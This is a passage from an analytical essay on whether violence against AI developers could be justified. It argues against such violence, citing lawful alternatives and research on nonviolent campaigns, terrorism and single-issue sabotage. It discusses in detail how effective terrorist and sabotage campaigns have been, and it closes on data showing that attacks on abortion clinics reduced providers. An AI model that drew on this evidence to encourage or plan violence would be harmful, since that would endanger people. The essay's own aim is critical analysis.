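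The airstrike would still differ from a private attack. The governments involved would have debated the rule publicly, warned the other country and given it time to comply. They could also stop every other large cluster.

### States that make obedience impossible

A reader in Russia found the distinction between lawful and unlawful force strangely hard to grasp, and later realised that living there was the reason. According to this reader, Russian law defines fraud so broadly that it covers almost any business, and it is a crime to call the war in Ukraine a war. Such laws are meant to be broken, so that the government can punish whomever it likes and call it the rule of law. Obeying the law doesn't make people safe, though they can lower their risk by keeping out of sight.

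Yudkowsky can agree that this is not lawful force in his sense, since he limits the claim to states that function well. But his treaty has to work in Russia too, and the same reader thinks it might. When Russia's government could not block software that evades its censorship, it ordered technology companies to block their customers from using it, and they began to. A dictator convinced that superintelligence would kill him could presumably stop companies from building it. The treaty would then depend on whether he was convinced and whether other countries could check that he was complying, and much less on whether Russian courts were fair.

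Bad government does not make private violence effective either. The reader recalls that before the war, many Russian dissidents rejected calls for firebombs because the regime was much better at violence than they were and ordinary people would never support them if they started the violence.

### Parliament against Charles I

The English Civil War is a harder case. Parliament fought and defeated King Charles I in the 1640s, and he was executed in 1649. The reader who questioned why only states may use force argues that Parliament was justified because it followed rules the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. If so, a group without official approval might sometimes have a better claim to use force than the government does.

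The rules were in dispute, however. In the 1630s Charles wanted to make every community in England supply the navy with a ship, or the money to build one, without asking Parliament. *Ship-Money* (Graber 2020) recounts that he first asked his judges whether a king could demand this in an emergency, and they said he could. Their advice supported him when he collected a tax that many of his subjects thought illegal.

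The legality of his trial was also unclear. The House of Commons created a special court for it, and *From The Meanest Man to King Charles I* notes that nobody had put an English king on trial before and that the court arguably had no right to try anyone. Charles asked by what lawful authority he had been brought there. According to an admiring article in The Spectator, his judges could answer only by silencing him, and by then just 80 members were still allowed to sit in the Commons. One can believe that Parliament was right to resist the king and still doubt that its remaining members had the authority to kill him.

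Even on the most favourable view of Parliament, its example does little to justify attacking an AI company. Members of Parliament represented counties and towns, argued their case in public, and could negotiate and keep a bargain. The American colonists also acted through a congress, which claimed to defend rights that English law already recognised. A lone attacker represents nobody. If anything, the attacker resembles Charles, who claimed special powers because of an emergency and wanted to decide for himself whether one existed.

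### When governments refuse to act

Another reader asks, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" This reader thinks technology companies have enough money to block any serious law. Governments may fail to act even without corruption. They agreed to control nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and one commenter on the essay argues that they won't restrict AI until it has done something comparably frightening. That will be too late if humanity can't recover from the first such event.

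That is a good reason for pessimism about governments, but private violence would not help where they had failed. A government that refuses to restrict AI because it considers AI vital to national security will protect it with the police and, if necessary, the army. To prevail, attackers would have to defeat the United States, China and every other country that wanted the technology. As noted in one reply to the question, this is much harder than winning a vote in a legislature.

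People who fear AI disagree with their governments about whether the danger is real, or how great it is. A state cannot owe every citizen protection against whatever that citizen fears, since many of these fears conflict. It owes them a fair chance to prove that they are right, which includes freedom to publish the evidence, courts that will hear them, and elections in which they can replace the people who ignore them. While they have that chance, defenders of violence have a weak case for saying that the state has failed to protect them and that they may therefore protect themselves. If a government imprisoned researchers for warning about AI, those researchers would have a much better claim that the law had abandoned them. In the United States and Britain, the warnings are legal and widely published, and some politicians have acted on them.

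Authority to use force against AI development comes in degrees. A treaty signed by nearly every country, with inspectors and an agreed procedure for dealing with violations, would have the most. A national law has authority over companies in that country. An alliance that bombs a country outside it has less authority, and a single country that bombs another based on its own intelligence has less still. A private attacker has none, because nobody else has agreed to the rule the attacker is enforcing, checked the evidence for it, or kept the power to call off the attack.

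### The lawful alternatives in late 2026

Opponents of AI have had their most visible successes against data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, estimated that by early 2025 residents had helped block $18 billion worth of projects and delay another $46 billion. Many of these residents were worried about electricity bills, water or noise. A developer who loses in one county can also apply in the next. Yudkowsky thinks a local ban may keep electricity cheap for a while but will not prevent extinction. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a rule, perhaps in response, against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations.

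The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field. It has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. The same article reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This ban might be easier to pass and addresses the step Yudkowsky fears most, but on its own it would bind only the United States.

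An agreement among many countries is the least advanced of the three. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office that day, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the right countries for such an agreement, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. But the compact is only a proposal so far, and none of these measures would forbid building a superintelligence.

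Yudkowsky's organisation has drafted a treaty under which countries would gather the specialised chips needed for the largest AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. Sceptics reply that powerful countries break such promises. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against it, and North Korea joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and built a bomb anyway. But about 21 years passed between North Korea's signature and its first nuclear test, and a delay that long would be worth far more than anything an attacker could hope to achieve. A more serious worry is that researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, which would make cheating easier to hide.

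Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, suggest that workers could create the pressure for a ban. If AI destroyed jobs quickly in many countries, trade unions, which have far more members than any AI safety group, might demand a worldwide halt to the most advanced research. The plan may require campaigners to let automation go ahead, or even speed it up, until people are angry enough. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious, but they think it is better than allowing AI accidents to happen to frighten the public into a ban, which they place closer to terrorism. Unions can also oppose automation without first encouraging it.

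None of these efforts has yet stopped a company from building more powerful AI, and someone who expects superintelligence very soon may doubt that any will succeed in time. Even then, an attack meets the necessity condition only if it would do enough better than the lawful options to justify the extra harm. An attack cannot replace those options because it could at best gain time, which people would still have to use to agree on a treaty or learn how to control a superintelligence. If neither is possible, the attacker has killed people for a few more months at most, and if either is, the attack endangers the negotiations and research that everyone's survival depends on.

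## What comparisons of violent and nonviolent campaigns show

Political scientists have compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in revolutions and wars of independence, and their best-known finding is that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. People who oppose violence over AI can cite this finding against the fourth premise, that an attack would reduce the danger, and against the fifth, that nothing less harmful would work as well. But the finding is weaker than its fame suggests, and revolutions are a poor guide to what an attack on an AI company would do.

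### The 323 campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Erica Chenoweth is a political scientist now at Harvard, and Maria Stephan then worked for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, which promotes knowledge of nonviolent methods. They defined nonviolent resistance as strikes, boycotts, demonstrations and other refusals to cooperate. This definition is wider than civil disobedience, since a boycott can be legal, but it excludes lobbying, electioneering and legislating.

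A campaign had to be a continuous series of actions with a political goal and recognisable leaders, so a spontaneous riot did not count. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to end a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth took the nonviolent campaigns from scholarship on protest movements and asked experts which cases were wrong or missing. They took most of the violent campaigns from a database of wars within states, which includes only conflicts that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classified a campaign as violent if its members committed a significant amount of violence.

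A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. A movement that wanted independence but won only limited autonomy counted as a "limited success". The rest, including campaigns still going on in 2006, counted as failures. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

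### Why nonviolent campaigns might win more often

The main explanation for the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns is that more people join them. An armed group needs recruits who are willing to kill and to risk being killed, whereas almost anyone can protest by staying home from work. In their book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that nonviolent campaigns are physically and morally easier to join and require less commitment. A larger movement can disrupt more of a country's daily life, and its members have more friends and relatives among the people the government depends on.

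Some of those people may then change sides. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) gives the examples of Serbian security forces who refused to shoot demonstrators in 2000 and white South African business owners who came to support the movement against apartheid. A soldier can join an unarmed crowd fairly safely, but rebels who have been killing his comrades might kill him too.

Repression also harms a government more when its victims are unarmed. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed the armed resistance along with nearly a third of the population. From 1988 the independence movement relied mainly on protest. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and a British film-maker's footage of the massacre caused outrage around the world. Almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence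 in 1999, and East Timor became a state in 2002.

The statistics support only part of this theory. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. But nonviolent campaigns that faced repression were no more likely to succeed than those that did not. Large-scale defections from the security forces were also not significantly more common in nonviolent campaigns than in violent ones. Among successful campaigns, such defections occurred in 52 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 32 per cent of the violent ones, but soldiers may change sides because they can see who is winning. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect.

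### The 3.5 per cent rule

Chenoweth's research also gave activists a numerical target. According to the "3.5% rule", no government has survived a challenge in which 3.5 per cent of the country's population took part at the peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

The 3.5% rule has exceptions. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) reports that a movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 even though more than 6 per cent of the population had joined it. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* lists Brunei as another exception. Most successful nonviolent movements also never reached 3.5 per cent. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency, not a law, and thinks organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter as much as numbers.

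A movement that treats the figure as a target may also misunderstand why large crowds are associated with success. In a passage the Commons Library quotes, Chenoweth describes the people in the streets as "usually the tip of the iceberg", because many more support them at home. Organisers could conceivably gather 12 million people and still lack the wider support that a crowd of that size usually has.

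### Success since 2010

Chenoweth later extended the count to 2019. It then included 628 campaigns, of which 565 had ended.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the later study counted a success only if it came within a year of the campaign's peak. Still, both methods have clearly become less successful. Nonviolent campaigns now succeed about four times as often as violent ones, up from twice as often, but only because the success rate of violent campaigns has fallen even more steeply. The Ash Center's Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports a worse record for movements that demand democracy, about 90 per cent of which it says have been defeated since 2010.

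Chenoweth mostly blames the recent decline in nonviolent campaigns' success on changes in the movements, though governments may also have learned how to handle protest. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers can now summon a crowd online before they have built a lasting organisation, and they rely on marches when a general strike would put more pressure on a government.

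About a third of these movements had a violent fringe between the 1970s and 2010, and more than half did in the following decade. Chenoweth argues that street fighting gives a government an excuse to repress everyone, and that governments often infiltrate movements to provoke it. If those governments understand their own interests, their infiltration is a reason to think violence harms a movement. But people may also turn to violence because their movement is already losing, so some of the violence may result from failure rather than cause it.

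### Whether hopeless causes turn violent

The same problem affects the whole comparison. People with a good chance of winning peacefully have little reason to take up arms, so violent campaigns may fail more often because they were harder to win from the start.

A comment on the forum post *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* gives an example of how such comparisons could mislead. In the example, causes have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Those with less than a 10 per cent chance turn to violence, which triples their chances. The nonviolent campaigns then succeed 55 per cent of the time on average, and the violent ones 15 per cent, up from 5 per cent without violence. Violence looks much less effective, even though it improved the chances of every group that used it.

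Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns do not arise mainly against weak or gentle governments, and that they still do better when researchers control for the regime's type, military strength and level of repression. This helps, but researchers can control only for what they can measure, and a rebel leader's private sense that the cause is hopeless is hard to measure. Chenoweth and Stephan's book also used instrumental variables, a method that looks for something that influenced a movement's choice of tactics but could have affected the outcome only through that choice. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reply that the assumptions behind these models are implausible and the estimates unstable.

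Researchers can also compare only groups that face long odds. *Resistance is not futile* (2026), a study of ethnic conflict, found that campaigns made up solely of excluded groups succeeded less often than those of privileged groups, but that minorities still did better with nonviolent than with violent tactics. In East Timor, the same people fought the same occupier by both methods and turned to protest after violence had failed, which is the reverse of what the forum comment imagines. But the Cold War had also ended, and Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, had fallen the year before the vote on independence.

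The imaginary example simply assumes that violence triples a group's chances, so it gives someone who thinks the campaign against superintelligence is nearly hopeless no reason to expect violence to help. If violence halved a group's chances instead, the violent campaigns would succeed 2.5 per cent of the time, and violence would again look much worse than nonviolence. The objection weakens the evidence that violence does harm, but it doesn't provide the evidence that violence helps, which the fourth premise requires.

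### The failures nobody recorded

A nonviolent movement that the police break up in its first month may leave no trace in the historical record, whereas a war with a thousand dead will. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) addresses this bias toward cases that are easy to find. If historians overlook failed nonviolent campaigns more often than failed violent ones, the measured success rate of nonviolence is too high.

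Some evidence suggests that they do. Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought the dataset should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those (about 27 per cent) succeeded, almost the same rate as the average for violent campaigns. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the dataset had missed some cases but said that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Alexei Anisin argued that the dataset also leaves out many successful violent revolutions.

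Researchers would have to have missed a great many failed nonviolent campaigns to account for the gap in the simple percentages. If they found 100 nonviolent campaigns and 53 succeeded, they would have to have missed about 104 failures, and no successes, for the true rate to be 26 per cent, the same as for violent campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan ran a similar test, counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still was not more successful.

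The results are much more fragile after accounting for other differences between campaigns. Dworschak reran the eight regressions in the 2011 book, which estimate the advantage of nonviolence while controlling for different sets of factors. Nonviolence did better in all eight, but the difference was not statistically significant in three and was significant only by a lenient standard in two more. The most complete model could use only 134 of the 323 campaigns, and its estimate of the advantage was smaller than its standard error. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Dworschak concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, which he distinguishes from saying that nonviolence does not work.

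The book had marked the three weak results as highly significant, with a footnote saying that the marks referred to the combined effect of nonviolence and the number of participants. There is some reason to combine them, since nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants, and a model that compares only campaigns of the same size leaves out that benefit. But a reader who missed the footnote would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

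Crabtree and Holbein are harsher. They say that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that its advantage becomes unreliable under reasonable changes to the models. They find "no clear basis" for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but say this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they produced a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

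Speed also matters to people who think there is little time left. A study led by Ilker Kalin found that nonviolent movements tend to succeed sooner as well as more often, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026). This comparison may suffer from the same selection problem, since easy causes probably win faster too. But it doesn't support the common belief that violence works faster than persuasion.

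### Guerrillas, riots and mixed campaigns

Many movements use both violent and nonviolent methods. The African National Congress fought apartheid with strikes and boycotts but also had an armed wing, so putting it in either category leaves out part of what it did. About 40 per cent of the campaigns that Chenoweth classifies as nonviolent had a violent fringe. East Timor counts as a nonviolent success even though its guerrillas never disbanded. During the violence after the 1999 vote, their leader ordered them to stay in their camps and not fight back.

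A critic could argue that the armed wing contributed to the success in these cases. Chenoweth answers that movements with some armed violence tend to do worse than those that stay nonviolent, although this pattern could also arise because struggling movements turn violent.

Riots are harder to classify because rioters are violent but have no guns. According to *3.5% rule*, Anisin objects that the dataset ignores this unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars. He thinks it was crucial to some revolutions. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley similarly found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that riots tended to accompany political liberalisation in non-democratic countries. If they are right, some famous "nonviolent" victories were less peaceful than the label suggests, and a movement can win without being entirely peaceful. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley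 Shay have since revised the dataset to add cases and correct errors.

Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) discuss such objections in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*. Dworschak cites them among the scholars who find it difficult to say whether a campaign's main method was violent. But they also stress that the original study challenged the widespread belief that sufficiently ruthless violence always defeats nonviolent opponents. The study found that nonviolent campaigns were about as likely to succeed against repressive regimes as against milder ones.

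The research on riots gives little support for attacking an AI executive. A riot during a revolution involves a large crowd, and it may frighten a government mainly because it shows how many people have stopped obeying. One person firebombing a house at night shows that person's anger but gives no sign of widespread disobedience.

### From revolutions to AI policy

Campaigners against superintelligence want a law and a treaty, and aren't trying to overthrow anyone. Chenoweth and Stephan's figures are of little use for judging campaigns with such aims. The two researchers deliberately left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, which would have been a closer comparison. Chenoweth notes that there have been thousands of campaigns for causes such as women's rights, environmental protection and corporate accountability, but that the published statistics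 concentrate on revolutions and independence movements because the data on those are better.

In *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Matthews sympathetically criticises Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, for making this mistake when it relied on the 3.5 per cent rule to seek a change of policy in a liberal democracy. Much of what AI campaigners do, such as lobbying legislators and supporting candidates, also falls outside Stephan and Chenoweth's definition of nonviolent resistance. Their 53 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance of getting a treaty. A treaty may be easier to win than a revolution, because no ruler has to give up power, or harder, because several rival governments have to agree.

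One result suggests that nonviolence has a larger advantage in democracies such as the United States and Britain, where most of these campaigners live, than under dictatorships. Stephan and Chenoweth scored governments from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, and estimated that each additional point improved a nonviolent campaign's chances by 23 per cent and a violent campaign's by about 7 per cent. However, this estimate comes from the same disputed dataset.

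The proposed mechanisms may apply more widely than the percentages. An AI company depends on its engineers much as a government depends on its soldiers. An employee who resigns and speaks out, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, is perhaps the closest equivalent of a defecting officer. Engineers seem less likely to side with a movement whose members attack their colleagues. A peaceful protester who goes to jail for sitting in a doorway may also win sympathy that an attacker would not. These are reasonable guesses, but the study of revolutions cannot confirm them.

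The violent campaigns in the data resemble attacks over AI even less. Because of the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, nearly all were wars, fought by organisations that could replace their losses and sometimes hold territory. Support from a foreign state almost tripled their chances of success. A lone attacker has no army or foreign sponsor and would not have been included in the dataset, so even the 8 per cent success rate since 2010 probably overstates such a person's chances. Terrorist groups are a closer comparison, and Stephan and Chenoweth note that these groups have done much worse than insurgents.

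## What terrorism and single-issue violence have achieved

How badly terrorist groups have done depends on what counts as success. Researchers find that very few achieved their stated aims, though some find that many won at least some concession from a government. Most of this research concerns groups that fought for territory or revolution. Violent campaigns against a particular industry or practice more closely resemble an attack over AI, and some had local effects.

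### How often terrorist groups achieve their aims

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The department lists groups that attack non-combatants, even if they mostly fight soldiers. The groups had 42 policy goals, and Abrahms counts three of these, or 7 per cent, as wholly or partly achieved. Hezbollah drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka from 1990. The Tigers never gained an independent state, however, and the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. The success rate rises to 17 per cent if it includes what Abrahms calls limited successes, such as al-Qaeda's progress towards expelling American forces from the Persian Gulf. By comparison, a leading study of economic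 sanctions, which few people consider very effective, found that they work 34 per cent of the time.

Abrahms scored the groups generously. He credited every success to terrorism, even where a peace process might have contributed, and did not mark a group down for provoking a response that damaged its cause. But the list may make terrorism look less effective than it is, because it would not include a group that won and disbanded before 2001. It leaves out the Algerian independence movement, for example, which used terrorism and won in 1962.

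All three successes were among the groups' eight territorial goals. The groups achieved none of the 22 goals that involved transforming or destroying a society, and none of the 12 that were ambiguous or of some other kind. A ban on superintelligence would belong with those 12, since it would not require a country to give up land or change its political system.

The choice of target mattered even more. All three successes came from groups that mainly attacked military and diplomatic targets, and groups that mainly attacked civilians had none. Abrahms counts businesses as civilian targets, so an attack on an AI company would be in the category that always failed. Weak groups may attack civilians because they can't fight an army, so their weakness might explain why they failed. But according to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research, Abrahms found in 2012 that attacks on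 civilians still made concessions less likely after he controlled for each side's strength and the scale of the group's aims.

Larger samples give similar results. RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) summarises research by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki on 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered, and 268 had ended. Of the 268, 43 per cent reached a political settlement, 40 per cent were broken up by police and intelligence agencies, 10 per cent won, and 7 per cent were defeated by military force. About 27 groups therefore won, or 4 per cent of all 648. In *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), the historian Audrey Kurth Cronin studied 457 campaigns and found that fewer than 5 per cent fully achieved their aims. Many of the others collapsed through infighting or lost the support of the people they claimed to represent.

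Most of the groups that settled had narrow policy goals, so the settlements might encourage someone who wants only a ban on superintelligence. But governments settle with organisations that can promise to stop the violence, and a lone attacker cannot promise that other attackers will stop. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members also rarely won, while those with more than 10,000 won over a quarter of the time.

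### Why attacks on civilians suggest extreme aims

Abrahms explains the failure of attacks on civilians with correspondent inference, a theory from social psychology that people tend to infer what someone wanted from what their action caused. If a boy sees his mother close a door and the room becomes quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. When terrorists kill civilians, people see death, fear and economic damage, and conclude that the terrorists want to destroy their society, even if their actual demands are limited. A government that believes this has little reason to make concessions, because it doesn't expect them to end the violence.

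Abrahms applies the theory to Russia after the 1999 apartment bombings, the United States after 11 September 2001, and Israel during the first Palestinian uprising. He describes them as preliminary evidence, and the American case has an obvious weakness because al-Qaeda's aims really were extreme in some respects. The theory also can't explain every failure, since a government may understand exactly what a group wants and still refuse to avoid rewarding violence.

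An attacker who wanted only a treaty against superintelligence would probably be misunderstood in the same way. News reports would show a burning house and a frightened family, and many people would assume that the attacker hated technology or rich people. That assumption is more natural because some extremists do hate technology. Individualists Tending Toward Wildness, a group that began sending bombs to Mexican nanotechnology researchers in 2011, declared war on "modern hyper-civilized humanity", according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*.

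### Evidence that terrorism sometimes works

The political scientist Robert Pape judged terrorism to be much more effective. His paper *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) catalogued 187 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001. Almost all belonged to 16 organised campaigns, 11 of which were over by the end of 2001, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Pape found that the target government made significant policy changes in six of the 11. He argued that groups were using suicide attacks more often because they had learned that the attacks worked, especially against democracies, where voters are sensitive to casualties. But he also thought that suicide terrorism could win only modest concessions.

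Abrahms objects that ten of the 11 campaigns targeted three countries, and that Pape was too quick to credit the attackers with victory. Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167 per cent during the period. He also counted Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997, although Israel imprisoned hundreds of other Palestinian militants in those years. These were gains for the attackers, but they fell far short of the Palestinian state that some wanted or the destruction of Israel that others wanted.

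Gould and Klor (2009), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, studied only the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, to avoid comparing very different conflicts. Using surveys of Jewish Israelis before the six parliamentary elections from 1988 to 2006, they found that people in districts that had suffered more attacks became more willing to give up territory and accept a Palestinian state, and less likely to call themselves right-wing. Beyond a certain number of deaths, further attacks had the opposite effect. But only Jerusalem before the 2003 election passed that threshold, so they concluded that terrorism had been an effective strategy for the Palestinian groups.

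The same attacks led more Israelis to vote for right-wing parties. Gould and Klor reconcile the two results by arguing that the right-wing parties had themselves become more willing to compromise. But Klor, in a piece for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, also describes results suggesting that terror campaigns tend to backfire because they win votes for hawkish parties. Gould and Klor's comparison of opinion in districts that suffered attacks with opinion elsewhere could also miss effects on the whole country. If an attack in Tel Aviv hardened opinion throughout Israel, their adjustment for nationwide changes would remove that effect.

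Even if Gould and Klor are right, their result depends on the public believing that concessions would end the attacks. Israelis could believe this about giving up territory, because the people demanding it lived there and had leaders who could negotiate. An attack on an AI company would give the public no comparable way to end the violence through concessions.

Jakana Thomas, in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), found that terrorism also helped rebels in civil wars. She recorded, month by month from 1989 to 2010, whether African governments negotiated with 106 rebel groups and what they offered them. Each successful terrorist attack raised the odds of formal talks the following month by about 16 per cent. For an otherwise average group, the estimated probability of talks rose from about 30 per cent with no attacks to 88 per cent with 20. Groups that carried out more attacks also won larger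 concessions, including political ones. Thomas's explanation is that attacks show civilians that the government can't protect them, so some turn to the rebels, and that governments lose still more support when they retaliate indiscriminately.

Thomas's definition of terrorism covers violence against any non-military target, including government officials, so some of the attacks would not be terrorism in the narrow sense. Rebels may also attack more when they expect talks, to strengthen their position. More importantly, talks do not always lead to a settlement. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna examined how wars turned out for 104 rebel groups and found that those that attacked civilians indiscriminately were less likely to win or to reach a negotiated settlement, although their wars lasted longer. Thomas's and Fortna's findings could both be true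 if terrorism helps rebels survive and get invited to negotiations but makes a final agreement harder for either side to accept.

Thomas's result is unlikely to apply outside a war. In a summary for general readers, Thomas writes that war provides the context in which terrorism can work. The average group in the study was fighting an army and could offer frightened civilians some protection. People who feared an attack on an AI company would turn to the police for protection rather than to the attacker.

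### What counts as success

Abrahms accepts that terrorism often wins attention for a cause. After Palestinian militants killed 11 members of Israel's Olympic team in Munich in 1972, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to speak before its General Assembly within 18 months. The attack succeeded if its aim was to gain a worldwide audience for the Palestinian cause, but the Palestinians still had no state.

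Attention is worth less to people who fear AI because they already have a lot of it. The chief executives of the leading AI companies have signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Campaigners now need politicians to trust them enough to act on the warning, and an attack would shift attention from the warning to the attacker.

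Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, instead judge terrorism by whether a terrorist group's supporters gain, even if the group itself loses. They argue that a government may offer concessions to these supporters so that fewer of them help the group and it becomes easier to defeat. With AI, a government might arrest the attackers and pass some safety rules to satisfy everyone who shared their fear. This is perhaps the most plausible way for an attack to help, and it resembles the radical flank effect, in which extremists change how people see a movement's moderates. But the supporters in this theory give an organisation the resources to launch more attacks. A lone attacker has no such supporters for the government to win over, and most of the people who share the fear already oppose the violence.

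### From the Luddites to the Earth Liberation Front

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816. Their aims were fairly limited. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, stocking-makers had used knitting frames for generations and mainly objected to low wages, shoddy goods and employers who hired untrained workers. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers objected to machines that replaced them.

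The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, three of them for the murder. Machines kept replacing the cloth finishers. The stocking-makers also tried lawful politics, but in 1812 the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate their trade, so they had some reason to doubt that peaceful methods would work either.

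The Luddites did get some Nottinghamshire employers to raise wages for a time, though. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal, but workers who could not strike openly could still threaten an employer's property. The threat sometimes worked because each employer could meet the demand by paying more, whereas no single AI company could meet a demand to stop superintelligence.

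Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted the whole industrial system to collapse. His bombs killed three people and injured many others between 1978 and 1995. He offered to stop if a major newspaper published his manifesto, and The Washington Post did so in 1995. This was a partial success, but it also ended his campaign, because his brother recognised the ideas and the style, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996.

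Kaczynski's violence did not noticeably slow technology. It made his ideas famous and won him readers, although he said nobody put serious time into helping with his research until 2011. HSToday reports that many of his later admirers were neo-Nazis, whose racism he rejected. The far-right terrorist Anders Breivik copied parts of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. Kaczynski could not control how people used his ideas, and his bombings made it easy to dismiss any milder critic of technology as another Unabomber.

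The Weather Underground, a group of American radicals, wanted to end the Vietnam War and start a revolution at home. In March 1970, three members died when a bomb they were making exploded in a New York townhouse. The group then concentrated on damaging buildings, including the Capitol in 1971 and the Pentagon in 1972, and usually gave warnings so that people could leave. The FBI responded with illegal break-ins, which later led prosecutors to drop many of the charges, so some members escaped prison. There was no revolution, and by 1977 the group had largely fallen apart. American troops left Vietnam in 1973, but millions of people who had nothing to do with the bombings had already turned against the war.

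The Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front came closest to using sabotage as a long-term strategy. The first mainly opposed the use of animals, while the second also wanted to end modern civilisation. HSToday counts more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson by the two groups over three decades, none of which killed anyone. The groups caused nearly $43 million of damage within six years, including $12 million at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998. The Earth Liberation Front wanted to stop the resort expanding into a forest where lynx might live. Vail rebuilt, and the new ski area opened about a year later.

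The FBI's Operation Backfire led to arrests across the western United States from 2005. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which increased the penalties for damaging businesses that use animals and for threatening people connected with them. Civil liberties groups complained that the law could also deter lawful protest. According to HSToday, the federal crackdown after 11 September 2001 greatly reduced this kind of violence. Officials treated the two groups as a major terrorist threat even though the groups avoided deaths, and the groups did not stop logging, animal research or the growth of ski resorts.

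### Attacks on abortion clinics

Attacks on American abortion providers offer the best evidence on whether violence can reduce an activity directly. The attackers clearly aimed to stop abortions, and there are detailed records of how many took place and where. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2010) studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence between 1973 and 2003, mostly arson, bombings and chemical attacks, along with a few murders. They compared how abortions, providers and births changed in each county after its first attack with how they changed in counties that had no attack at the time.

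In counties where attacks took place, the number of abortion providers fell by 6 to 9 per cent and the abortion rate by 8 or 9 per cent, and both stayed lower for several years. The falls did not depend on how much the damage cost, which suggests that fear was partly responsible. After a murder, the number of providers outside hospitals fell by about three quarters, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few murders.

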